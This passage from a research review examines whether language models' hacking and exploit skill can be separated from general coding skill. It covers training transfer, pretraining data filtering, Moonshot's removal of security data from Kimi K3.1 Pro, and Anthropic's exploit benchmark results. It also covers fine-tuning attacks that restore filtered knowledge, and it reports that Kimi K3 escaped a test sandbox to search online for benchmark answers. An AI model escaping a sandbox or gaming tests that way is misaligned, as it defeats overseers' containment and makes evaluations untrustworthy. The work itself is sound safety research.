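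None of the six tests measured hacking. But the model improved at long command-line tasks, which have much in common with the network attacks described earlier, and it also worked in new harnesses, where SWE-agent-LM seems to have failed. Such training probably improves hacking at least somewhat.

Skills can transfer between tasks with different subjects. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark harder than SWE-bench, rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training on office tasks that included no software engineering. Office work, bug fixing and breaking into a network all require a model to use tools and keep track of a long job. If these skills carry over, a developer can't prevent all transfer to hacking by checking the training tasks for security content.

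The largest recent example that includes hacking scores is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its RL tasks were 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following long contexts. In all the security tasks, the model had to write an input that triggers a given bug, not a working exploit. Xiaomi also varied the harness during training so that the model wouldn't depend on one set of tools. On a coding test run in three harnesses that the model had never used, the average score rose from about 50% to 66%.

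The table compares the new models with their predecessor and with two leading closed models. DeepSWE tests models on long software projects, CyberGym tests whether they can trigger known bugs, and the last two columns show results on exploitation tests. All the figures come from Xiaomi.

| Model | DeepSWE | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.0 | 40.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
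| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 67.9 | 95.1 | 25.3 | 6.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 71.9 | 94.0 | 47.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | not given | 70.0 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 | not given | 78.5 | 30.3 |

Exploitation scores rose a great deal between the two Pro models, although the RL contained no exploitation tasks. That looks like transfer, either from coding or from practice at triggering bugs, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. Xiaomi also changed other stages of training, and after RL it trained the model to imitate several specialised models. The report doesn't give the amount of security material in those stages. These scores therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from coding (the 68%) and how much from triggering bugs (the 4%).

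Flash and Pro have almost the same CyberGym score and similar coding scores, but Pro scores about twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Practice brought both models close to the maximum at triggering bugs, but it didn't make them equally good at exploiting those bugs. Pro may be better at exploitation because it has over three times as many parameters.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores only about a point higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the coding test DeepSWE, but it scores 78.5 on ExploitBench, where MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 47.9. This is evidence against the idea that exploitation skill follows automatically from coding skill. However, one coding test is a poor measure of general skill, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro is further behind on some other tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, it scores 34.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9 and Claude Opus 5 49.0. General skill as measured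 by Terminal-Bench doesn't consistently predict exploitation skill either, because Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on it but does worse on both exploitation tests.

### Training on security tasks

Training on CTFs makes models better at CTFs, even with only a few hundred examples. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old competition challenges into working practice environments. Two existing models attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from published solutions, and solved 274. The researchers removed the hints from the records, kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on the resulting 486 verified records. Scores on the same three CTF sets as before rose by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the 32B model reached 31.9%.

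In the *Cyber-Zero* experiments, the same 32B model improved from 22.0% to 33.4% after training on 9,464 examples. CTF-Dojo therefore achieved most of that improvement with about a twentieth as many. Its examples may have been better, because they came from real systems, whereas in *Cyber-Zero* a second language model simulated the computer. Still, 486 examples are very few for learning cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering. More likely, the model already knew much of what it needed, and the training taught it to keep applying that knowledge over many steps.

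*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model even then, on easy code-breaking puzzles generated by a program. The model could run Python up to four times per puzzle. It earned 1 point for the right answer and smaller rewards for running code without errors and for using the correct format. After about 250 steps, it solved 88% of the test puzzles at least once in eight tries. Its success rate before training is uncertain because the paper's results table gives 10% and its summary gives 35%.

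At first, the model often wrote a suitable program and then made up an answer instead of running it. The share of attempts in which its code ran without errors rose from 39% to about 56%, mostly within the first 30 steps. The rate of correct answers rose slowly throughout training. Muzsai and colleagues attribute the gains to better use of tools and more orderly reasoning. Neither is specific to security, so the same training might have helped with ordinary programming, but they didn't test that.

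The researchers tested the model on picoCTF, a set of 120 challenges from across security, and the result depended on whether the model had received hints during training. A version trained with hints gained 11 percentage points and a version trained without them gained only 1, although the two scored almost the same on the code-breaking puzzles (90% and 88%). A model's performance on its training tasks is evidently a poor guide to how much it will improve on others. The picoCTF scores were low partly because 95 of the challenges came with files that the model's tools couldn't handle efficiently.

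Training smaller models on exploits has so far given them only some of the skills that exploitation requires. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 125 billion parameters on examples of exploit development, which raised its score on ExploitBench's 16 capabilities from 12.96% to 19.05%. The model could at best trigger bugs before the training. It then learned to build primitives inside the browser engine's sandbox for two bugs, but it never got past the sandbox. Exploitation may need both practice and a strong general model, which would also fit the gap between Xiaomi's Flash and Pro.

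Training models to repair vulnerabilities in some programming languages also improves their repairs in others. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, planted 1,034 vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects and fine-tuned models on successful attempts to deal with them. Success at patching C and C++ code rose by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. The models also got better at patching Go, JavaScript and Python, none of which appeared in the training projects. They may have become better attackers too, but the paper's main tests measure only repair. Lbath and colleagues warn that skill at CTFs transfers poorly to real software, so the CTF gains above may be weak evidence about real attacks.

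Some evidence suggests that attack strategy can be taught separately from the skill of carrying it out. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to plan how to trigger a vulnerability and left writing and running code to other models, whose weights were not changed. The plans improved the results of several such models. This is mildly encouraging for separation because it means that some of what makes a good attacker isn't part of coding skill. But it also means someone could pair a capable coding model that lacks attack strategy with a planner that has it.

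### From security back to coding and research

Developers also need to know how security practice affects other skills. If CTFs make a model better at debugging or research, leaving them out means losing that improvement, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them in. The gradient estimate implies some benefit wherever coding practice helps hacking, but no paper from 2026 seems to have measured how CTF training affects ordinary coding or research tasks.

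The closest result concerns defence. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models to write code with fewer vulnerabilities, and their scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose. The paper attributes the rise to habits of planning and testing for security. Careful testing is useful in any program, so this result doesn't imply that practice at breaking into systems would help as much.

Xiaomi came close to testing how training on one kind of task affects the others. It trained separate copies of one 9-billion-parameter model with RL on coding, security, office work and visual design. Training on coding raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 61.1 to 66.2, and training on triggering bugs raised the score on a test of that skill from 31.3 to 47.0. But *MiMo-V2.6* reports each copy's results only in its own subject, so it doesn't give the coding copy's hacking score or the security copy's coding score.

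Other researchers could fill in those numbers, because Xiaomi released the starting model, about 3,000 coding tasks, about 1,000 security tasks and the training software. They would need to add a test of exploitation and account for the starting model's earlier fine-tuning. About 14% of the text in that fine-tuning concerned cybersecurity, so the copy trained on coding might only be getting better at using hacking skills it already had.

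## Filtering the text and code a model first learns from

Models first learn about exploits during pretraining, so a developer could try to keep hacking skill out by deleting that material before training begins. If this data filtering works, someone who copies the weights or gets past the model's refusals will find little hacking skill to use. The main published experiments removed text about biology, medicine and weapons, and none was designed to remove hacking skill. Filtering worked well for some of those subjects, so it may also work for hacking if hacking resembles them.

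### From a word list to a retrained model

Pretraining sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes text on dangerous biology in stages. The researchers had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training set without further checks.

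A word list flags many harmless documents, because a hospital leaflet and a paper on making a virus more infectious might both mention pathogens. The flagged documents can therefore go to a classifier, in this case a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. It scores how likely each document is to be dangerous, and the developer removes those scoring above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

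The classifier's threshold determines how many hacking documents it misses and how many harmless ones it removes. In a made-up example, 3,000 out of a million documents teach hacking. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it removes 2,850 hacking documents and 9,970 harmless ones. The harmless documents removed would probably be mostly pages about debuggers, memory and network administration, which look most like hacking. If the losses were spread evenly across subjects, they would hardly matter. A higher threshold keeps more of those pages but also lets more hacking text through.

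Next, the developer trains two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Both should be trained on the same amount of text, so O'Brien and colleagues repeated some documents for the filtered models. The tests should include the subjects closest to the filtered one, such as ordinary biology when the filter targets dangerous biology, because a filter that removes too much does the most damage there.

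### Two attempts to remove weapons knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including a mid-training stage that covered the last 50 billion. Their stricter filter used only the word list and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. A milder version used the classifier during mid-training to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged, and removed 5.0% of mid-training documents.

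The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to bioweapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. On this version, models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

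The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. Scores rose but stayed well below those of the same model trained without filtering. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo one such safeguard, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

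This attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing power required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the biology test and its related datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Such data is probably much easier to get for hacking, because exploit write-ups and solved CTFs are public. The CTF-Dojo training described earlier needed only 486 examples, although its models had already been trained on unfiltered text.

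The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Combining such prompts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tested.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a four-option test of such knowledge, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the loss as a share of the score above chance is

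$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The central estimate is that two thirds of the knowledge remained.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code at the threshold they chose. For code, they measured how well the model predicted existing programs. A model can predict programs well and still be worse at fixing a difficult bug, so a filter aimed at hacking would need a harder test of coding.

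Chen and colleagues also had trouble judging their classifiers. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones, and compared several classifiers on these. A large model following written instructions did best, ahead of a small model fine-tuned for the job. But when they used the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions, the filter stopped working, and the score for harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Security text might cause the same problem, since a useful description of an attack can appear in a bug tracker or a code comment and look nothing like a tutorial.

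### Deleting single tokens

A mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and deleting the whole document wastes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces them.

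Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Removing tokens harmed biology knowledge less than removing documents did, for the same damage to medical knowledge. After filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their biology scores fell slightly. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

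To measure the effect across model sizes, they asked how much computing the filter wasted. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as developers spend more computing on training. Suppose a filtered model used an amount of computing $C$ and has a loss of $L$ on medical text. The researchers trained a series of unfiltered models and estimated the amount of computing, $C_0(L)$, at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. Then

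$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the stricter form of token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, a slowdown of over 7,000 times. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times.

These ratios make the difference in loss look larger than it is, because each further improvement in loss takes far more computing than the last. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by about 19%. The 7,000 figure is also probably an extrapolation beyond the smallest model. Computing rises roughly with the square of model size when developers scale up the data in step, so the smallest model would have used about 1/870 of the largest one's computing. Still, the exam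 results suggest that the filter removed most of the medical knowledge.

Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning better than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. Models trained with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as much text as those treated with a leading unlearning method. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The two teams studied different subjects, compared filtering with different methods and measured recovery differently, so it's hard to say which result would apply to hacking.

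Deliberately flipping some of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective, even when the error rate rose only slightly. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. How much hacking skill filtering can remove therefore depends on how well a classifier can recognise the text that teaches it.

### Rare facts and common skills

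O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked on biology when other teams had less success with toxic language. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude, but answering their biology questions requires precise facts that come from a small share of the documents. For example, a model that was not trained on the answer would have little basis for deducing which of several viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells works in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

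Hacking skill doesn't fit neatly into either group. The attacker in the earlier example of the overlong message uses several kinds of knowledge, and a model can learn much of it from text that has nothing to do with attacks. Roughly:

| What the attacker needs to know | Where a model can read about it |
|---|---|
| A missing length check lets data overwrite memory | Programming textbooks, bug reports |
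| What a program keeps next to the storage area | Compiler and operating system manuals |
| How to inspect memory while a program runs | Debugger guides |
| How to turn a stray write into a controlled one | Mostly exploit write-ups |
| How to escape a browser's sandbox | Mostly exploit write-ups and security talks |

Filtering also leaves more behind when a skill appears in more documents. If a filter catches 95% of the documents that teach something, a fact found in 20 documents survives in one, while a technique found in 200,000 survives in 10,000. Even a perfect filter for security text would keep the material in the first three rows of the table, because removing it would ruin the model's ability to program. If reinforcement learning can build on weak traces of a skill, as it did in the small arithmetic models described earlier, the remaining material could matter a great deal.

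Rathi and Radford point out a related weakness in their own method. Their classifier finds text about medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. In their experiments, removing the first also removed the second. With hacking, the two could differ much more. A kernel developer's account of a strange crash might teach a model more about exploitation than a news story about a data breach, yet a security classifier would be more likely to flag the news story.

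A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), a reader raised this objection to O'Brien, who led the biology experiments. The reader argued that a model would rebuild dangerous knowledge with the same reasoning that makes it useful, so preventing this would mean weakening its reasoning in general. The objection seems stronger for hacking than for biology, because discovering a missing fact about a virus would take a laboratory, whereas a model can learn about a program by running it, watching it crash and trying again. Mythos Preview's V8 exploit, described earlier, suggests that leading models can already do some of this.

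But the last two rows of the table are a reason to try filtering anyway. Exploit write-ups, the source code of attack tools and published CTF solutions have a distinctive vocabulary and are often on specialist sites, so they should be relatively easy to find. They also cover the steps between triggering a bug and controlling the machine, where most models still fail. A developer could remove only the material on turning bugs into exploits and keep everything on finding and fixing them. The resulting model would probably still be good at finding vulnerabilities but might be worse at exploiting them, at least until it became strong enough to work out the techniques itself.

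### Filtering security text

Developers can find security text at scale. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a model built for cybersecurity work, fine-tuned a small classifier to pick security text out of FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, and used the results for further training. A developer could use the same kind of classifier to remove security text, but it would have to make finer distinctions, because a general security classifier also picks up advice on passwords and secure programming. Someone who wanted to fine-tune a filtered model on security text could also gather plenty of it this way.

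The closest experiment to a hacking filter is in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly studies a way to confine knowledge to a removable part of a model, but the researchers also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. For some of these, they left out about 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, networking and operating systems, but kept 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code and 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text.

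The researchers scored each model by the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0.5 means the filtered model did only as well as the unfiltered one had halfway through training. At 800 million parameters, filtered models scored 0.99 on the general text and code, so removing the specialist papers barely reduced their performance there. When the researchers hid the labels on half of the data, the filter missed many of the papers, and the models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. That average covers virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as well as security.

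This is an encouraging sign that filtering can preserve general skill, but it is little evidence about whether filtering limits a model's ability to carry out attacks. Academic papers are a small part of the web's material on hacking, and the researchers did not search the web text or the code for exploits. Their filter also removed papers on networks and operating systems, which a systems programmer might want. They tested only text prediction, because models this small can't carry out attacks. The only kind of code they tried to filter was Lisp, which was an easy case because it looks unlike most other languages, whereas exploits are usually written in the same languages as ordinary software.

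Roland and colleagues also compared seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using filtering that kept virology and removed security, nuclear physics and Lisp. The larger the models, the further the filtered ones fell behind unfiltered models of the same size on the missing subjects. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend with medicine. This trend doesn't rule out stronger models filling in the gaps, because both teams measured filtered models against unfiltered ones, which also improve with size. As Roland and colleagues note, larger filtered models were still better in absolute terms at the missing subjects than smaller ones. Absolute skill matters because an attacker needs an exploit that works, regardless of how much better an unfiltered model would have been. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the same research, acknowledges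 that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Developers can filter code as well as prose. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) used an automatic checker to remove Python functions with detectable vulnerabilities from a training set. A model trained on the remaining functions wrote code with fewer security problems than one trained on all of them, and its programs worked about as often. Xia and Alalfi wanted safer code and did not test whether the model became worse at attacks. But their result eases the concern that a model that has read less about attacks might write less secure software, because it may be able to learn secure coding from good examples instead.

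O'Brien has said he wants to know how far developers can filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. He called this "plausibly difficult", but added that he had expected the same of biology. By autumn 2026, he had become more doubtful about filtering as a defence for models with downloadable weights, because attackers can fine-tune such a model or give it the missing information. He also thought Moonshot's reported results for data filtering in a new Kimi model looked fairly weak.

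O'Brien changed his mind largely because of AI agents. In 2025, he and his colleagues had argued that a model that has to look up dangerous facts offers little extra help, since a person could look them up too. He now considers that argument a mistake from the chatbot era. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments day and night still help him enormously. Similarly, an attacker could give a filtered coding agent a public exploit write-up and have it do the slow work of adapting the method to another program. This is harder than finding an answer in an abstract, because a write-up about one bug doesn't contain the exploit for another. But adapting code to new circumstances takes general programming skill, which the filter is meant to leave intact.

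No published experiment seems to have removed exploit write-ups and attack tools from pretraining data and then tested the model on real attacks. A small model can't show whether such a filter reduces hacking skill, because it would fail to write exploits even without the filter. Even Meta's much larger Code World Model mostly failed at that. Researchers with modest budgets could still test whether filtering makes a small model worse at debugging. To test whether it reduces hacking skill, they would need an otherwise identical unfiltered model that can write exploits, and so a far larger training run. Stella Biderman, who proposed the biology experiments, told Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that even work on that scale is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups. She said the large AI companies could afford it but reveal very little about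 their pretraining.

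## Leaving security material out of later training

After pretraining a model, a developer can still leave security material out of mid-training and reinforcement learning. This costs far less than repeating pretraining on filtered data. It might also be enough to limit hacking skill, if a model needs later practice to turn what it has read about exploits into working ones. Moonshot and Anthropic have both tried this, or something close to it, with very large models. Moonshot also trained a version with the security material left in, which provides a comparison that most evidence about leading models lacks.

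### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to release its weights in early November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a model with nearly three trillion parameters. The company used much more computing power for the later stages of training than it had for K3, and ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once.

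Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that as Moonshot scaled up later training, the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities grew steadily along with its other skills. The company traced this to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mix. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous to Moonshot, because somebody chose to include the security tasks, even if they didn't involve writing exploits.

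For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It then compared the released model with a checkpoint that it had trained without the removal. The test was an internal one, using recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing while the usual defences are on. It gets three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

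| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data left in | 90.5% |

The released model kept most of the improvement over K3:

$$\frac{81.0 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 83\%$$

Coding practice and security practice probably teach some of the same skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing a guess about a crash, so each could partly make up for the absence of the other. A model trained on the security tasks alone might also have kept much of the gain, so the result doesn't show that general training caused 83% of the improvement and security training 17%. But a developer who wants a good coding model will keep the coding tasks anyway, so the 83% is the relevant figure for whether hacking skill can be separated from general skill.

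The hacking score fell 9.5 points from the unfiltered checkpoint's 90.5, or about 10%. Calculating selectivity would also require the unfiltered checkpoint's scores on ordinary coding tests, which Moonshot doesn't seem to have published. The removal probably did little harm to coding skill, because the released model is a very strong programmer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If the removal lowered coding skill by 1%, selectivity would be about 10. That would be an impressive ratio, but a highly selective method can still remove very little skill, and this model can still write exploits for four in five of the test's vulnerabilities.

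The released model also scored much higher than K3 on outside tests of hacking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Scores rose from 58% to 95% on the firm's version of CyberGym, from 41% to 64% on its broader index of cyber skill, and from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks. The gains were much smaller on a physics test (23% to 25%) and on scientific programming (59% to 61%). Hacking therefore improved together with long command-line work, while some other kinds of reasoning hardly improved.

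### The difference may be only two tasks

After rounding, the four scores on Moonshot's exploit test match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. This suggests the test had 21 tasks, but Moonshot doesn't seem to have published the number, and a test with 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages. If there were 21, removing the security data lowered Kimi's score from 19 tasks to 17, which moved it from one task ahead of DeepSeek's open model to one task behind.

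A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. If the two Kimi checkpoints were equally good and their six failures (two for one and four for the other) fell at random, one checkpoint would beat the other by at least two tasks about two times in three. Moonshot would need about 210 tasks for each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 81% and 90.5% at the usual 5% significance level, though it would need fewer if it compared the checkpoints task by task. But chance can hardly explain the rise from 7 tasks to 17, so it is much more certain that the released model improved than that the filter held it back.

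The three attempts per task could also hide part of the filter's effect. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it solves the task within three attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

If all the tasks were equally hard, the published scores would imply per-attempt success rates of about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the unfiltered checkpoint. The released model would then have kept 72% of the gain instead of 83%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they show how allowing many attempts can make two models look more alike.

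Cheating could have the same effect, because some recently disclosed vulnerabilities have public exploits. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox and went online to look for a benchmark's answers.

K3 may also be an unusual starting point. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's output) might explain why K3 was so weak at exploits. A model trained this way could learn a lot about programming but little about exploits, because the leading American companies try to block requests for them. If so, K3 started with less exploit skill than its general skill would suggest, and some of the later jump was catching up. Another developer's model might gain less exploit skill from general training alone.

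Finally, Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training. K3 presumably kept whatever it had learned about exploits in pretraining, and RL on ordinary coding tasks could build on it. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model would do if its developer filtered every stage.

### The released model on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first model with downloadable weights to reach this level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

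| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | completed 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | completed 2 of 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | completed 1 of 10 | completed 0 of 10; best attempt step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | completed 0 of 12 | completed 0 of 12 |

The model starts inside Doing Life, a small company network with basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. In the advanced version, the model starts outside with no passwords and has to get in through a vulnerable website. AISI planted a route in both versions, but not in Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra solved.

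Both models used the same tools and had no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot offers it to customers. Kimi refused nothing in these tests, and a successful attack by it cost about $42.

K3 had been much weaker at this kind of work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 jointly with AISI on the older range The Last Ones. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. No one seems to have run the unfiltered K3.1 Pro checkpoint on a range, so the filter may have lowered its skill at network attacks somewhat. Even so, a model whose developer had tried to remove security practice from its later training matched one of the best closed models from four and a half months earlier.

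This is roughly what we would expect if network attacks depend mostly on general skill at long command-line jobs. It gives little evidence about exploit development, which AISI's test didn't cover. Ten or twelve attempts per range are also too few to detect a modest difference between the models.

### Anthropic's Opus models

Anthropic has tried both lowering hacking skill and not training for it. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it tried to reduce the model's cyber skill while leaving other abilities alone. It doesn't seem to have published the method or a comparison with the same model trained without that step. In Lee and Brumley's tests of V8 bugs, described earlier, Opus 4.7 did only slightly worse than GPT-5.5, so it doesn't stand out as weak.

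Comparing Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, wouldn't show whether the attempt worked either, because the rest of the training changed too. If the hacking scores stayed level while coding improved, the reduction might have cancelled out a gain from better coding, or better coding might not have raised the hacking scores in the first place.

Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. It attributes whatever hacking skill the model has to general improvement. SecurityWeek describes the model's weakness at exploits as intended, which goes a little further than Anthropic's own wording. The word "deliberately" does not rule out some incidental practice, and neither did "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview.

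Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards off and compared it with Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, and with Mythos 5. The tests cover different parts of an attack:

- In OSS-Fuzz, the model receives one of about 830 entry points into open-source programs, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores something for causing a memory-related crash and more for each further degree of control. The top score is for a hijack, which means redirecting the program to instructions of the attacker's choosing.
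- In the Firefox test, described earlier, the model has to turn one of the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into an exploit that copies a secret file.
- In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's set of 41 V8 bugs, Anthropic ran each bug ten times, and in half of the runs it told the model to keep trying if it stopped early.
- In CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, the model has to carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated organisation with monitoring software and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

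In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on all of these except CyScenarioBench, so the table includes it too.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full hijacks | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench: full code execution in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
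| CyScenarioBench: solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | not reported |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them. Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, compared with 75% at running code in V8, 55% at exploiting Firefox, 41% on CyScenarioBench and 31% at full hijacks.

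General skill doesn't seem to explain this gap. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, and that the two are about equally capable at AI research and development. If exploit writing followed from programming and reasoning, the two models should write exploits about equally well. It seems more likely that Opus 5 missed some practice. If so, exploitation would be the part of hacking that a developer can most easily leave out, which fits the earlier account of the steps from a crash to a working exploit.

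### How large the gap really is

Opus 5 may not have caught up at finding flaws as fully as the OSS-Fuzz result suggests. Three models of different strength all scored between 78% and 80%, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 though it is better at exploitation. Probably about a fifth of the targets are too hard for all three, or impossible within the test's limits. A test with more moderately hard targets might show that Opus 5 is behind at finding flaws too.

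Anthropic draws the same conclusion about finding vulnerabilities from the Firefox test, where Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But this test gives the model the crashes, so it doesn't have to find anything. Partial progress means gaining control of a register, a small storage slot in the processor, which is an early step of exploitation. The Firefox results therefore suggest a gap between the early and late steps of an exploit, in addition to any gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

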